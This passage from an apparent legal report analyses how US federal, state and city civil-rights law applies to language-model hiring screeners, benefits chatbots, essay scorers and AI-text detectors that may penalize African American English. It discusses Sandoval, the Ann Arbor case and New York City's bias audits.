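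Under Section 1981, a civil rights statute from 1866, the defendant's role doesn't matter, because the statute forbids race discrimination in contracts by anyone, not just employers. But it covers only intentional discrimination, which is why Lin dismissed Mobley's claim under it. A claim against a laboratory would usually fail for the same reason.

The claimant would also have to trace the penalty to the laboratory's training, because the vendor's instructions, scoring guide or further training could have introduced it instead. She could run her test answers through the versions of the model from before and after preference tuning, using the vendor's instructions each time, but the laboratory may have the only copy of the earlier version. Evidence of bias in the reward model would not be enough by itself because, as with Starling, that bias may not carry over to the tuned model. She would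 not have to trace the penalty to win against the employer, which is responsible for the screener's effect wherever the penalty began.

### How contracts shift the cost

Companies along this chain use contracts to decide who pays if an applicant wins. Vendors commonly make the customer responsible for complying with employment law, disclaim any promise about the tool's results, and cap their liability at a year's fees. Under such a cap, an employer that pays $100,000 a year for a screener and spends $2 million to settle a discrimination suit could recover at most $100,000 from the vendor.

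Laboratories shift risk to the companies that use their models. The Llama 3.1 license requires users to cover third-party claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model. In its October 2025 usage policies, OpenAI prohibited customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. This kind of rule helps a laboratory argue that nobody delegated hiring to it. The argument would be weaker if the laboratory had advertised its model for screening applicants or knew that a large customer was ignoring the rule.

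These terms do not bind the applicant, who never signed them. She can sue any company that the law makes liable, and a vendor that is an employer's agent cannot avoid liability by citing a clause that makes the customer responsible.

An employer that loses also cannot count on recovering the cost from its vendor. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII has no right under the statute to make another responsible party share the cost. A vendor can agree by contract to repay the employer, but courts may refuse to enforce the agreement. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the Fourth Circuit would not let a developer of inaccessible apartments shift its whole liability to the architect, because the developer might then have had less reason to obey the law. That case arose under housing and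 disability statutes, but a court could apply the same reasoning to an employer and its vendor.

Employers may get more protection from terms that apply before anyone sues. They can negotiate the right to test the screener on their own applicants' answers, to receive notice before the vendor changes the underlying model, and to cancel if the tool penalizes a dialect. They can also ask for the vendor's bias tests, but a vendor may refuse because sharing privileged results with a customer can waive the privilege that kept Workday's tests from the plaintiffs.

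## Public services and schools: Alexander v. Sandoval and the Ann Arbor case

Title VII covers only employment, so a person who asks a state agency's chatbot about health coverage, or a child whose school grades essays with software, must rely on a different statute. Title VI of the same 1964 Act covers nearly all school districts and benefits agencies because they take federal money, but it gives private plaintiffs much less recourse than Title VII does. A lesser-known education statute, which a federal judge in Michigan applied to African American English (AAE) in 1979, gives some schoolchildren more recourse than Title VI.

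### Title VI, *Lau* and *Sandoval*

Title VI forbids discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in any program that receives federal financial assistance. Like Title VII, it does not mention language or dialect. Recipients accept this duty as a condition of funding, and the federal department that provides the money can cut it off or ask the Justice Department to sue. A vendor that sells a chatbot to a state agency usually isn't a recipient, so the claim would normally be against the agency.

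The statute also requires federal departments to write rules to carry it out. From 1964, those rules barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had a discriminatory effect, even without intent to discriminate. Using a chatbot that serves one racial group worse than another would fit that wording well.

The Supreme Court relied on those rules in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974). San Francisco had more than 2,800 pupils of Chinese ancestry who did not speak English. About 1,000 received extra English lessons, and the other 1,800 or so sat in ordinary classes they couldn't follow. The Court ruled for the families without asking whether the school district meant any harm. It reasoned that giving children the same books and teachers was not equal treatment if some of them could not understand the lessons.

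The Court later took a narrower view in a case about driving tests. Alabama made English its official language in 1990 and soon stopped offering its written test in at least 14 other languages. Martha Sandoval, a Mexican immigrant according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Actions to Sue for Civil Rights Violations in Federally Assisted Programs*, argued that the policy had a disparate impact by national origin. She won in two lower courts but lost 5–4 at the Supreme Court in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). The justices held that she could not sue over the policy and did not decide whether it was lawful.

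Justice Scalia reasoned that Title VI itself forbids only intentional discrimination. A rule against unintended effects therefore forbids conduct that the statute permits, so the right to sue under the statute does not extend to the rule. The section that authorizes such rules does not help plaintiffs either, because it instructs federal departments and gives individuals no rights. The Court also said that it had since rejected *Lau*'s broader reading of the statute.

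Justice Stevens suggested in dissent that plaintiffs could use Section 1983, which lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights. The Third Circuit rejected that approach for its region later the same year, in a case about a cement plant in Camden, New Jersey, and a 2002 Supreme Court decision made it unlikely to succeed elsewhere. In practice, that left federal departments to enforce the rules on discriminatory effects.

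### The withdrawal of the rules on effects

Several federal departments have now removed the effects test from their Title VI rules. The Department of Justice (2025) did so on December 10, 2025. The Department of Education (2026) followed on July 24, 2026, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same that day, according to LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title VI regulations*. EducationCounsel (2026) reports a similar step by the Labor Department.

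Each department's rules cover only the programs it funds. HHS pays for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and the Agriculture Department pays for food stamps. A lawyer therefore has to check the rules of the department that funds the program at issue.

The Justice Department argues that Title VI has a single best meaning, which *Sandoval* settled, and that disparate-impact rules push recipients to balance their results by race. The first argument is weaker than it sounds because *Sandoval* assumed the rules were valid without deciding the point (Education Week, 2026), and in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985) the Court had described an earlier decision as allowing departments to address unjustified disparate impacts by regulation. But a department may repeal even a valid rule, and the Justice Department said its policy reasons alone would justify the repeal.

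Challengers may do better on procedure, since neither the Justice Department nor the Education Department let the public comment first. Justice relied on an exception for rules about grants and benefits. Education would have more trouble using that exception because the General Education Provisions Act largely removes it for the department's rules on financial assistance. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), Mitropoulos and Hildonen, of the law firm Nixon Peabody, expected a legal challenge to the Education rule. No court appears to have set aside any of these rules by early December 2026.

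A successful challenge to the repeal would change little for an individual. *Sandoval* would still prevent her from suing to enforce the restored rule, and the Justice Department would be unlikely to enforce it for her. The department did little enforcement even before the repeal. It counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of its grant recipients in the five fiscal years to 2024, though it made about 5,900 awards in 2023 alone.

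The federal rules may have had more effect by making districts cautious than by being enforced. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, quoted in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), said that districts may be more likely to keep a harmful policy if they know the department won't investigate it. In 2024, the rules still gave a district choosing a grading tool a reason to ask about its results by race, but they have since been rescinded.

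The Justice Department says in its rule that unequal results still count as evidence of intent, and it kept a provision that recipients should have racial data on the people they serve. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* explains that a court can infer intent from circumstances such as the history of a decision, the events leading up to it and departures from the usual procedure. If an agency tested its chatbot with every group of users except the residents of Black neighborhoods, a plaintiff could use that omission as evidence of intent.

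### Language-access policy since 2025

Federal policy on language has moved in the same direction. In 2000, President Clinton ordered agencies to help people with limited English use federally funded programs. President Trump revoked that order in March 2025, when he declared English the official language. According to Education Week (2025), the Justice Department issued guidance that July to minimize "non-essential multilingual services."

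The federal government pulled back its guidance to schools in stages. In August 2025 it withdrew a 2015 letter explaining what schools owe pupils who are learning English. Chalkbeat's *Trump administration rolls back pivotal guidance about educational rights of English learners* (2025) found that neither the Education Department nor the Justice Department had issued its usual public notice. In October 2026 the two departments declared seven documents, including guidance on English learners, "not enforceable" and put them under review. Modan (2026), in *Trump administration*, links the review to the Supreme Court's 2024 decision that courts need not defer to agencies' readings of statutes. On December 3 the Education Department announced it was rescinding 118 more documents.

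Craven (2025), writing for an advocacy group, is right that schools still have duties to English learners, because guidance only explains the law. Since *Sandoval*, those duties have rested more on the education statute at issue in Ann Arbor than on *Lau*. AAE speakers lose little directly, because they are fluent in English and the language-access policies were for people with limited English.

One of the withdrawn documents is more relevant to dialect. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that the December group included guidance on AI bias, probably *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the department's civil rights office issued in November 2024. One example in the guidance was a detector of AI-written text that made far more errors on essays by non-native English speakers.

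### A benefits chatbot that misreads AAE

Suppose a state Medicaid agency replaces most of its telephone staff with a chatbot. A woman types, "My mama been on Medicaid, do she need to send y'all anything?" With the stress on "been," as in Rickford's "She bin married," this means her mother still has Medicaid. The chatbot responds as if her mother's coverage had ended, with instructions for applying. Her mother misses the renewal deadline and loses her coverage.

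No published study appears to have tested a working benefits chatbot on AAE. Yang found that models reason somewhat less accurately on problems in AAE, so a chatbot could plausibly serve AAE speakers worse, but Yang tested reasoning problems rather than questions about Medicaid. The best-documented failure of an American government chatbot is New York City's MyCity, which gave business owners wrong legal advice. The Markup reported in 2024 that the chatbot had told landlords they could turn away tenants who used rental assistance. The reporters tested whether the answers were correct, not whether they varied with the user's dialect.

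The daughter and her mother could complain to HHS, which now pursues only intentional discrimination under Title VI. They could also sue the agency under Title VI or the Constitution, but they would have to prove intent. Under *Feeney*, proving that an official kept the chatbot after staff reported the problem would probably not be enough.

The mother's most useful right is the hearing that federal Medicaid law guarantees to anyone whose coverage the state ends. There she can argue that the agency misled her, without having to prove racial discrimination. A hearing might restore her coverage, but it would not change the chatbot.

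Some state laws add a way to challenge the chatbot itself. After *Sandoval*, Illinois passed the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, which forbids state and local government to use methods of administration that have a racially discriminatory effect and lets individuals sue. In California, people can seek a court order against disparate impacts in programs that the state runs or funds. Mitropoulos and Hildonen point out that the federal repeal leaves state civil rights laws in force. In a state with no comparable statute, private parties may be unable to challenge an unintended discriminatory effect.

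A plaintiff in Illinois would still have to show a gap between races. Suppose the chatbot gives wrong answers to 10% of questions in Standard American English (SAE) and 20% of questions in AAE, and 30% of Black users and no white users write in AAE. Black users then get wrong answers 13% of the time and white users 10%. With 500 Black and 1,000 white users, z is about 1.75, which is not statistically significant. With 5,000 Black and 10,000 white users, z is about 5.5, which is significant. A statewide service has that many users within weeks, so sample size would be less of a problem here than in a case about applicants to a small employer.

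The data may also be easier to find than in a hiring case. Benefits agencies commonly ask applicants for their race, and an agency could match those records to its chat logs. People who know AAE would still have to decide which answers were wrong, because a reader who misunderstands the question will mark a wrong answer as right.

### The Ann Arbor case

In 1977, Black children from the Green Road housing project sued over their education at Martin Luther King Junior Elementary School in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Most of the school's pupils were white, and many came from much richer families. The children who sued were reading badly, and their families said the school had blamed learning or behavior problems without considering the children's language.

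The suit began as a broad attack on how the school treated poor Black pupils. In *Martin Luther King Jr. Elem. Sch. Children v. Michigan Board of Education* (1978), Judge Charles Joiner narrowed it to a single claim under the Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974. That Act requires school systems to take "appropriate action to overcome language barriers" that keep pupils from participating equally in lessons. Congress passed it a few months after *Lau*, and the introduction to extracts from the Ann Arbor opinion describes the Act as in effect writing *Lau* into law. Nothing in the provision limits it to foreign languages, and Joiner saw no reason to add that limit.

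By the trial in 1979, four of the original 15 children had moved away. Linguists testified that the children spoke AAE at home and that it had regular rules. In *Martin Luther King Jr., Etc. v. Ann Arbor Sch. Dist* (1979), Joiner accepted this and found that the barrier was the teachers' reaction to the dialect. He did not find that the children and their teachers were unable to understand each other, and the children could adjust their speech for the teachers. But a teacher who hears a child read "he is running" aloud as "he runnin" may think the child has misread the words, when the child has understood them and said them in AAE. A child whose teacher keeps treating her home speech as wrong may stop trying to read.

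The school board broke the law by failing to help its teachers deal with this. Joiner ordered the board to submit a plan within 30 days. The plan he approved in August trained the school's teachers to recognize AAE and to use that knowledge when teaching children to read SAE. He treated learning to read SAE as the goal and did not order the school to teach in AAE or to teach it as a subject.

For an AAE speaker, the Act has two advantages over Title VI. It expressly lets individuals sue, and the Fifth Circuit held in *Castañeda v. Pickard* (1981) that its language provision does not require proof that the school meant to discriminate. *Sandoval* and the repeal of the Title VI rules do not affect either advantage.

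The decision is a weak precedent, however. The board did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed it, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. No appeals court appears to have extended the Act to AAE since. Courts also leave schools considerable freedom in choosing a remedy. Under *Castañeda*, they ask only whether a program rests on a sound educational theory, whether the school carries it out properly and whether it works after a fair trial. In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), the Supreme Court added that the Act does not require equal results. The Act applies only to public school systems, so university students cannot use it.

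Even the remedy that Joiner approved has become politically awkward. Modan reports in *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (2026) that one of the documents withdrawn in December had said Title VI permits training on racism and cultural competency. The withdrawal does not make it unlawful to train teachers in AAE grammar, but a cautious district may worry that such training will look unlawful.

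### Automated essay scoring

Schools already let software grade writing. Texas has used an automated engine to score most written answers on its state tests since December 2023, with people rescoring about a quarter of them. Teachers also paste essays into general chatbots. Several studies have looked for unequal scores, mostly by race or first language rather than dialect.

In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024), Johnson and Zhang, of the testing organization ETS, had GPT-4o score about 13,000 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, while human scores averaged 3.7. GPT-4o scored Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower than human scorers did, and Black, white and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 points lower each.

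That result is less reassuring for AAE speakers than it looks, because the study treats the human scores as correct and measures how far the model departs from them. If the human scorers marked down good arguments because of AAE grammar, a model that did exactly the same would show no gap.

A writer's first language also seems to affect scoring. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on more than 25,000 essays. The model could, to some extent, infer from an essay whether English was the writer's first language. Its scores for non-native writers were less accurate when it had correctly identified them as non-native, which suggests that signs of a second language affected the score.

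*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) tested written feedback instead of scores. The researchers gave four models the same 600 eighth-grade essays with different descriptions of the pupil. When the description mentioned race, language background or a disability, the models often gave more praise and less substantial criticism. This resembles the slight preference for Black-sounding names in the hiring experiments, but in a classroom the leniency is a harm, because a child who is praised instead of corrected has less chance to improve. The Ann Arbor families had also complained that teachers expected too little of their children.

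None of these studies isolates AAE. The direct test would be to score the same essay in two dialects, as reward-model audits do, but with real pupils' writing and a real grading guide.

The obvious defense for a school that used a biased scorer is that SAE is part of what it teaches. The Ann Arbor decision supports this defense, since the purpose of the remedy was to help the children master SAE. A school may tell a pupil that "he runnin" does not belong in a formal essay and take off a mark for it. A claim that every deduction for AAE grammar violates the Act would almost certainly fail.

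The school's defense covers only the part of the grade that measures SAE. Suppose a scorer gives separate marks out of six for ideas, organization and grammar. It gives the SAE version of an essay 5, 5 and 5, and the AAE version 4, 5 and 3. The school can defend the two points lost on grammar because it is teaching SAE, but not the point lost on ideas, because the ideas are the same in both versions. If that lower ideas score helped to place a child in a remedial class, she would have an argument close to the one that succeeded in 1979, that the school mistook a difference in language for a difference in ability and did nothing to correct the mistake. The same reasoning would apply to a science answer, since the lesson isn't about SAE.

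Feedback can fall short even when the score is fair. If a program marks every missing "is" as a careless slip, advice to proofread won't help an AAE speaker who left the verb out by following a rule she has known since early childhood. She needs to see how AAE and SAE differ. Hanni Taylor tested this approach in a small experiment at Aurora University in Illinois, published in 1989. Black students who studied the contrasts between AAE and SAE cut the AAE features in their formal writing by 59%, while students who received conventional instruction used slightly more of them than before. A school could ask a vendor to include this kind of feedback in its tool, and the experiment would help show that the approach rests on a sound theory.

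Whether the Ann Arbor reasoning would apply to a scoring tool therefore depends on what the school does with the output. Joiner held the board liable because it had given its teachers no help with a problem that experts could describe, not because some teachers misheard some children. A district has probably taken appropriate action if it tests its scorer on AAE, has teachers review low marks and explains dialect differences to pupils, even if some gap in scores remains. If it does none of this and relies on the scores to sort pupils, its position is much closer to that of the Ann Arbor board.

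### AI-text detectors

A detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Language models tend to choose likely words, so many early detectors measured how predictable a text was and flagged it if it was too predictable. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, so these detectors can flag their writing too.

*GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the 91 essays, the rate fell to about 12%.

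Those detectors are now old, and some later ones are far better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector it tested made almost no errors on passages of reasonable length. The passages came from sources such as news articles, reviews and résumés, so the result may not apply to a struggling 13-year-old's homework.

The problem for second-language writers may not extend to AAE speakers. Yang found that AAE text is more surprising to language models than matching SAE text, so a detector that looks for predictable text should, if anything, flag AAE less often. Yet in a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, 20% of Black teenagers said a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-written, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino teenagers. The survey relies on self-reports and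 can't separate the software's errors from the teachers' suspicions. A teacher who knows that a pupil speaks AAE may doubt that the pupil wrote a polished essay in SAE, with or without a detector.

An AAE speaker can also get into trouble when the detector correctly identifies AI wording. If she writes a draft herself and asks a chatbot to rewrite it in SAE, a detector may flag the result because some of the wording is the model's, even though the argument is hers. Whether this use of a chatbot is cheating depends on the school's rules and on whether the assignment was testing her command of SAE.

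The Equal Educational Opportunities Act would best fit a detector case in which the pupil was still learning English. A school that kept punishing such pupils based on a tool it knew was unreliable for them would be adding to a language barrier it has a duty to reduce. An AAE speaker's claim is weaker because she would first need evidence that the tool makes more mistakes on writing like hers. She has a simpler protection if a public school suspends her. Under *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the school must tell her the accusation, explain its evidence if she denies it, and let her give her side, and she could bring her notes and earlier drafts.

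## State and city rules on automated decisions

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, so someone who loses a job because she writes in African American English (AAE) may have to ask a state or city regulator for help. California, Illinois and New Jersey prohibit hiring tools with unjustified unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. Colorado and New York City mainly require companies to disclose how they use such tools. None of the five requires anyone to test a tool for dialect bias.

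Colorado's act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The other four rules were in force in early December 2026.

| Rule | Bans unintended unequal effects | Companies it covers | Decisions it covers | Language and origin | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, but it leaves existing discrimination law in place | Developers and deployers | Hiring, education, public services | Mentions limited English only in its rules on notices | Attorney general |
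| California civil rights regulations | Yes | Employers, and vendors acting as their agents | Employment | National origin, accent, English proficiency | Civil Rights Department and individuals |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Yes | Employers | Employment | National origin | Department of Human Rights and individuals |
| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | Yes | Employers, schools and other service providers, and those who aid them | Hiring, education, many public services | National origin | Division on Civil Rights and individuals |
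| New York City Local Law 144 | No | Employers and employment agencies | Hiring and promotion | None (audits use race, ethnicity and sex) | City consumer and worker agency |

### Colorado's replacement act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination," including unlawful unequal effects. The protected traits included race, national origin and limited proficiency in English. AAE speakers are fluent in English, so they would have had to rely on race. Still, the duty of reasonable care would have given developers a reason to look for a dialect penalty.

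The legislature delayed that act, then replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care and regulates technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score or ranking can qualify. The act exempts spell-checking, so it would not cover a program that only flagged AAE spellings, but it would cover a model that lowered an applicant's score because of them.

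An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain the tool's role and how to request more information, including the tool's name, version and developer. A plaintiff could then test the version used to evaluate her.

A rejected applicant can also ask for human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer must consider the original evidence, such as the written answer, and must not simply defer to the tool. But the act does not require the reviewer to know AAE, and one who mistakes it for bad grammar may agree with the low score. Applicants can correct false personal data but have no right to correct a score.

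The act also covers education and public benefits, but it exempts "classroom personalization" and "customer service triage" when they do not materially influence access to a service. An essay grader that only suggests exercises would probably be exempt, unlike one whose scores decide admission to a program. A Medicaid chatbot that gives an AAE speaker bad advice would probably be exempt too, unless it helps determine eligibility.

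Developers have to give deployers a description of a tool's training data, intended uses and known limitations. The word "known" weakens this duty, because a developer that has never tested for dialect bias has nothing to disclose about it.

The act leaves discrimination claims to existing state law but requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share. It also voids contract terms that make one company cover the other's liability for the other's own discrimination, so a vendor could not pass its share to the employer this way. The act makes an exception for a developer that met its disclosure duties and whose customer used the tool in a way the developer never intended.

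It is less clear whether the act makes a vendor liable when the older discrimination statute would not. One provision says a developer "may be held liable" under state discrimination law, which suggests that it does. But the act also says it creates no new private right to sue, so a vendor could argue that the provision only divides existing liability.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties. He must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. His office proposed detailed rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft extended duties to "midstream developers," which could include a vendor that builds on a laboratory's model.

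In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." A company that fails to disclose a dialect penalty it has never noticed would not be a high priority under that approach. The attorney general does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December.

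### Three states that prohibit unequal effects

Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination statute to automated decision systems. They prohibit discriminatory selection criteria, including proxies, defined as characteristics closely correlated with a protected trait. African American English could fit that definition because most of its speakers are Black. An employer could argue that the correlation is not close, since many Black applicants write in Standard American English. A plaintiff does not need to prove that dialect is a proxy if she can show an unjustified gap in outcomes between racial groups.

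California also comes closest to protecting dialect explicitly. Its separate national origin regulations cover a group's linguistic characteristics and prohibit discrimination based on accent unless the accent materially interferes with the job. The Ninth Circuit used the same test in *Fragante*. An AAE speaker would still have to persuade a court that African Americans are a national origin group, and the accent rule fits written answers poorly.

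The automated-decision regulations make testing relevant to a claim or defense, although they do not require employers to test their tools. The quality, scope and recency of the testing also matter, as do its results and the employer's response to them. An employer that had tested its tool only by changing applicants' names would have weak evidence that it had tried to avoid dialect bias.

Larger companies in California also face new privacy rules from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that these apply only when a system makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. A business must then let people opt out or appeal to a person who can change the result. A tool used only to assess applicants' ability is exempt from that requirement if it works "without unlawfully discriminating." An employer relying on the exemption would therefore have reason to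 test for a dialect penalty, though the rules do not specify such a test.

Illinois HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026. An employer may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion and firing, and must tell people when it uses AI for these decisions. The law also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The ban on discriminatory effects does not depend on which proxy caused them, though an employer might argue that lawmakers would have named dialect too if they had meant to cover it. It is also unclear whether an employer can raise business necessity as a defense. The amendment does not mention it, but Illinois courts often look to federal law in discrimination cases and may read the defense in.

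An older provision of the Illinois statute restricts workplace bans on an employee's native language. It gives Polish, Spanish and Chinese as examples and excludes "slang." An employer might call AAE slang, though linguists would disagree. Either way, the provision covers what employees speak at work and does not regulate how a tool scores applicants.

New Jersey's rules reach furthest beyond hiring. The state's Division on Civil Rights adopted them in December 2025, days after the Justice Department removed the effects test from its Title VI rules. They apply the state's Law Against Discrimination to employment, housing, credit, contracting and places open to the public, which include most schools and many government services. They address automated hiring tools and hold employers responsible for tools that others built. A New Jersey family could therefore challenge an automated essay scorer's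 unequal racial effects without proving intent, which *Sandoval* does not allow under Title VI.

### Duties of the laboratory, the vendor and the employer

Suppose a laboratory tunes a general language model and a vendor uses it to rank applicants' written answers. The tool ranks AAE answers below SAE answers with the same content, and the employer interviews the top-ranked applicants. Nobody intended the penalty or has tested for it.

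The employer has duties under all five regimes. In California, Illinois and New Jersey, it may not use the tool if the ranking produces an unjustified racial gap, though Illinois has not settled what counts as a justification. Illinois also requires notice to applicants. In Colorado, the employer must give notice, explain rejections and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer to obtain an independent bias audit of its hiring tool each year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, which under the city's rules means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that gives the ranking and the résumé equal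 weight can avoid the law, although the dialect penalty still affects who gets an interview. The city's separate Human Rights Law prohibits unjustified unequal effects, and individuals can sue under it.

Colorado imposes the most duties on the vendor, which must document the tool and could bear part of the fault for discrimination. In California, the vendor is liable if it screens applicants as the employer's agent, the theory that Mobley is using against Workday. The Illinois amendment addresses employers, so a plaintiff there would probably have to show that the vendor aided the violation. New Jersey also prohibits aiding discrimination, but a vendor that did not know the tool penalized a language variety would have a good defense. New York City's Local Law 144 imposes no duty on the vendor, though an employer may need the vendor's data for the required audit.

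A laboratory that sells only a general model would probably have no duties under any of the five rules. Colorado's act covers someone who makes a component for use in a decision tool, but not someone whose component is used in one without their actual knowledge. The act would cover a laboratory that sold a reward model for scoring applicants, because the laboratory would be marketing a component for hiring decisions.

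Colorado also has an exemption for chatbots and similar technology, which could protect a laboratory that knows its customers include hiring vendors. To qualify for it, the laboratory must not market or configure its model for consequential decisions, and its usage policy must prohibit using the model's output in them. OpenAI's October 2025 policy might not qualify, because it required human review of high-stakes employment decisions but did not ban using the output in them.

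### The missing dialect test in New York City's audits

Of the five, only New York City requires a statistical test, but its auditors do not have to compare dialects. In the earlier example of a screener that penalizes AAE, the employer would have to publish the ratio of 0.88 for Black applicants but not the 0.60 for AAE writers.

An audit can also miss the penalty altogether. If an employer has too little data on real applicants, the rules let the auditor use test data instead. An auditor who wrote sample answers in SAE and attached different races to them would get a ratio of 1.0, however severely the tool penalized AAE.

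Missing data on race can also distort the ratio, because auditors leave out people whose race is unknown. Suppose that 50 of the 150 AAE writers in the example do not state their race. Auditors then count 450 Black applicants, of whom 205 pass. The ratio rises from 0.88 to about 0.91, which makes the tool look fairer although it has not changed.

The city could close much of this gap by requiring auditors to rewrite a sample of answers in another dialect and compare the results. Applicants would not have to state their dialect or race. Choosing the dialects would be the harder part, since New Yorkers also speak Caribbean, South Asian and Spanish-influenced varieties of English, and auditors would need speakers of each to write and check the test answers.

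### Weak enforcement in New York City

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that their tools do not substantially assist a decision. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, because employers do not have to publish their reasons.

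The State Comptroller then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible noncompliance, while the department found one.

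According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble detecting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants therefore often do not know that a tool screened them, so they cannot complain about it. An AAE speaker would have even less reason to suspect a tool, because a rejection by software looks the same as any other.

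New York City promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144 after a state audit, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* reports that the department has since become more active, and describes a January 2026 settlement of more than $5 million over food delivery workers' pay. Companies may respond less to the penalties for hiring tools, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would cover race and sex rather than dialect.

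### Federal challenges and the states' response

Congress has so far declined to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which Proskauer says sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly preempting such laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do so.

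Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over Colorado's original AI act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a challenge to a state's AI rules. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional unequal effects and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

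Three days later, with both sides' agreement, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189. Once the attorney general adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot begin enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. As written, the order protects companies for the whole period, even if xAI loses. The new act will therefore probably take effect in January without enforcement, though individuals can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination law.

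The replacement removed both provisions the Justice Department attacked, so xAI may have to amend its complaint. Polis had released draft language in March, before xAI sued (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026), so the lawsuit does not fully explain Colorado's retreat.

The department's first argument would now threaten the rules in California, Illinois and New Jersey more than Colorado's, because those three states' rules still cover unintended effects. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues) suggests that the intervention could encourage challenges to other states' AI laws.

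Those states have a good answer, because Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something Title VII forbids. The administration could repeat its June 2026 argument that fear of liability pushes employers to adjust results by race, but an employer that stops deducting points for AAE from everyone's score does not classify anyone by race. However, Title VII's protection for state law would not settle a constitutional challenge.

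In *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, Creel and Rynarzewska list California, Colorado, Illinois and Texas as states filling the gap left by federal enforcement. Texas's 2025 AI law does little for someone challenging an unintended dialect penalty, because it requires intent and provides that unequal effects alone do not prove it.

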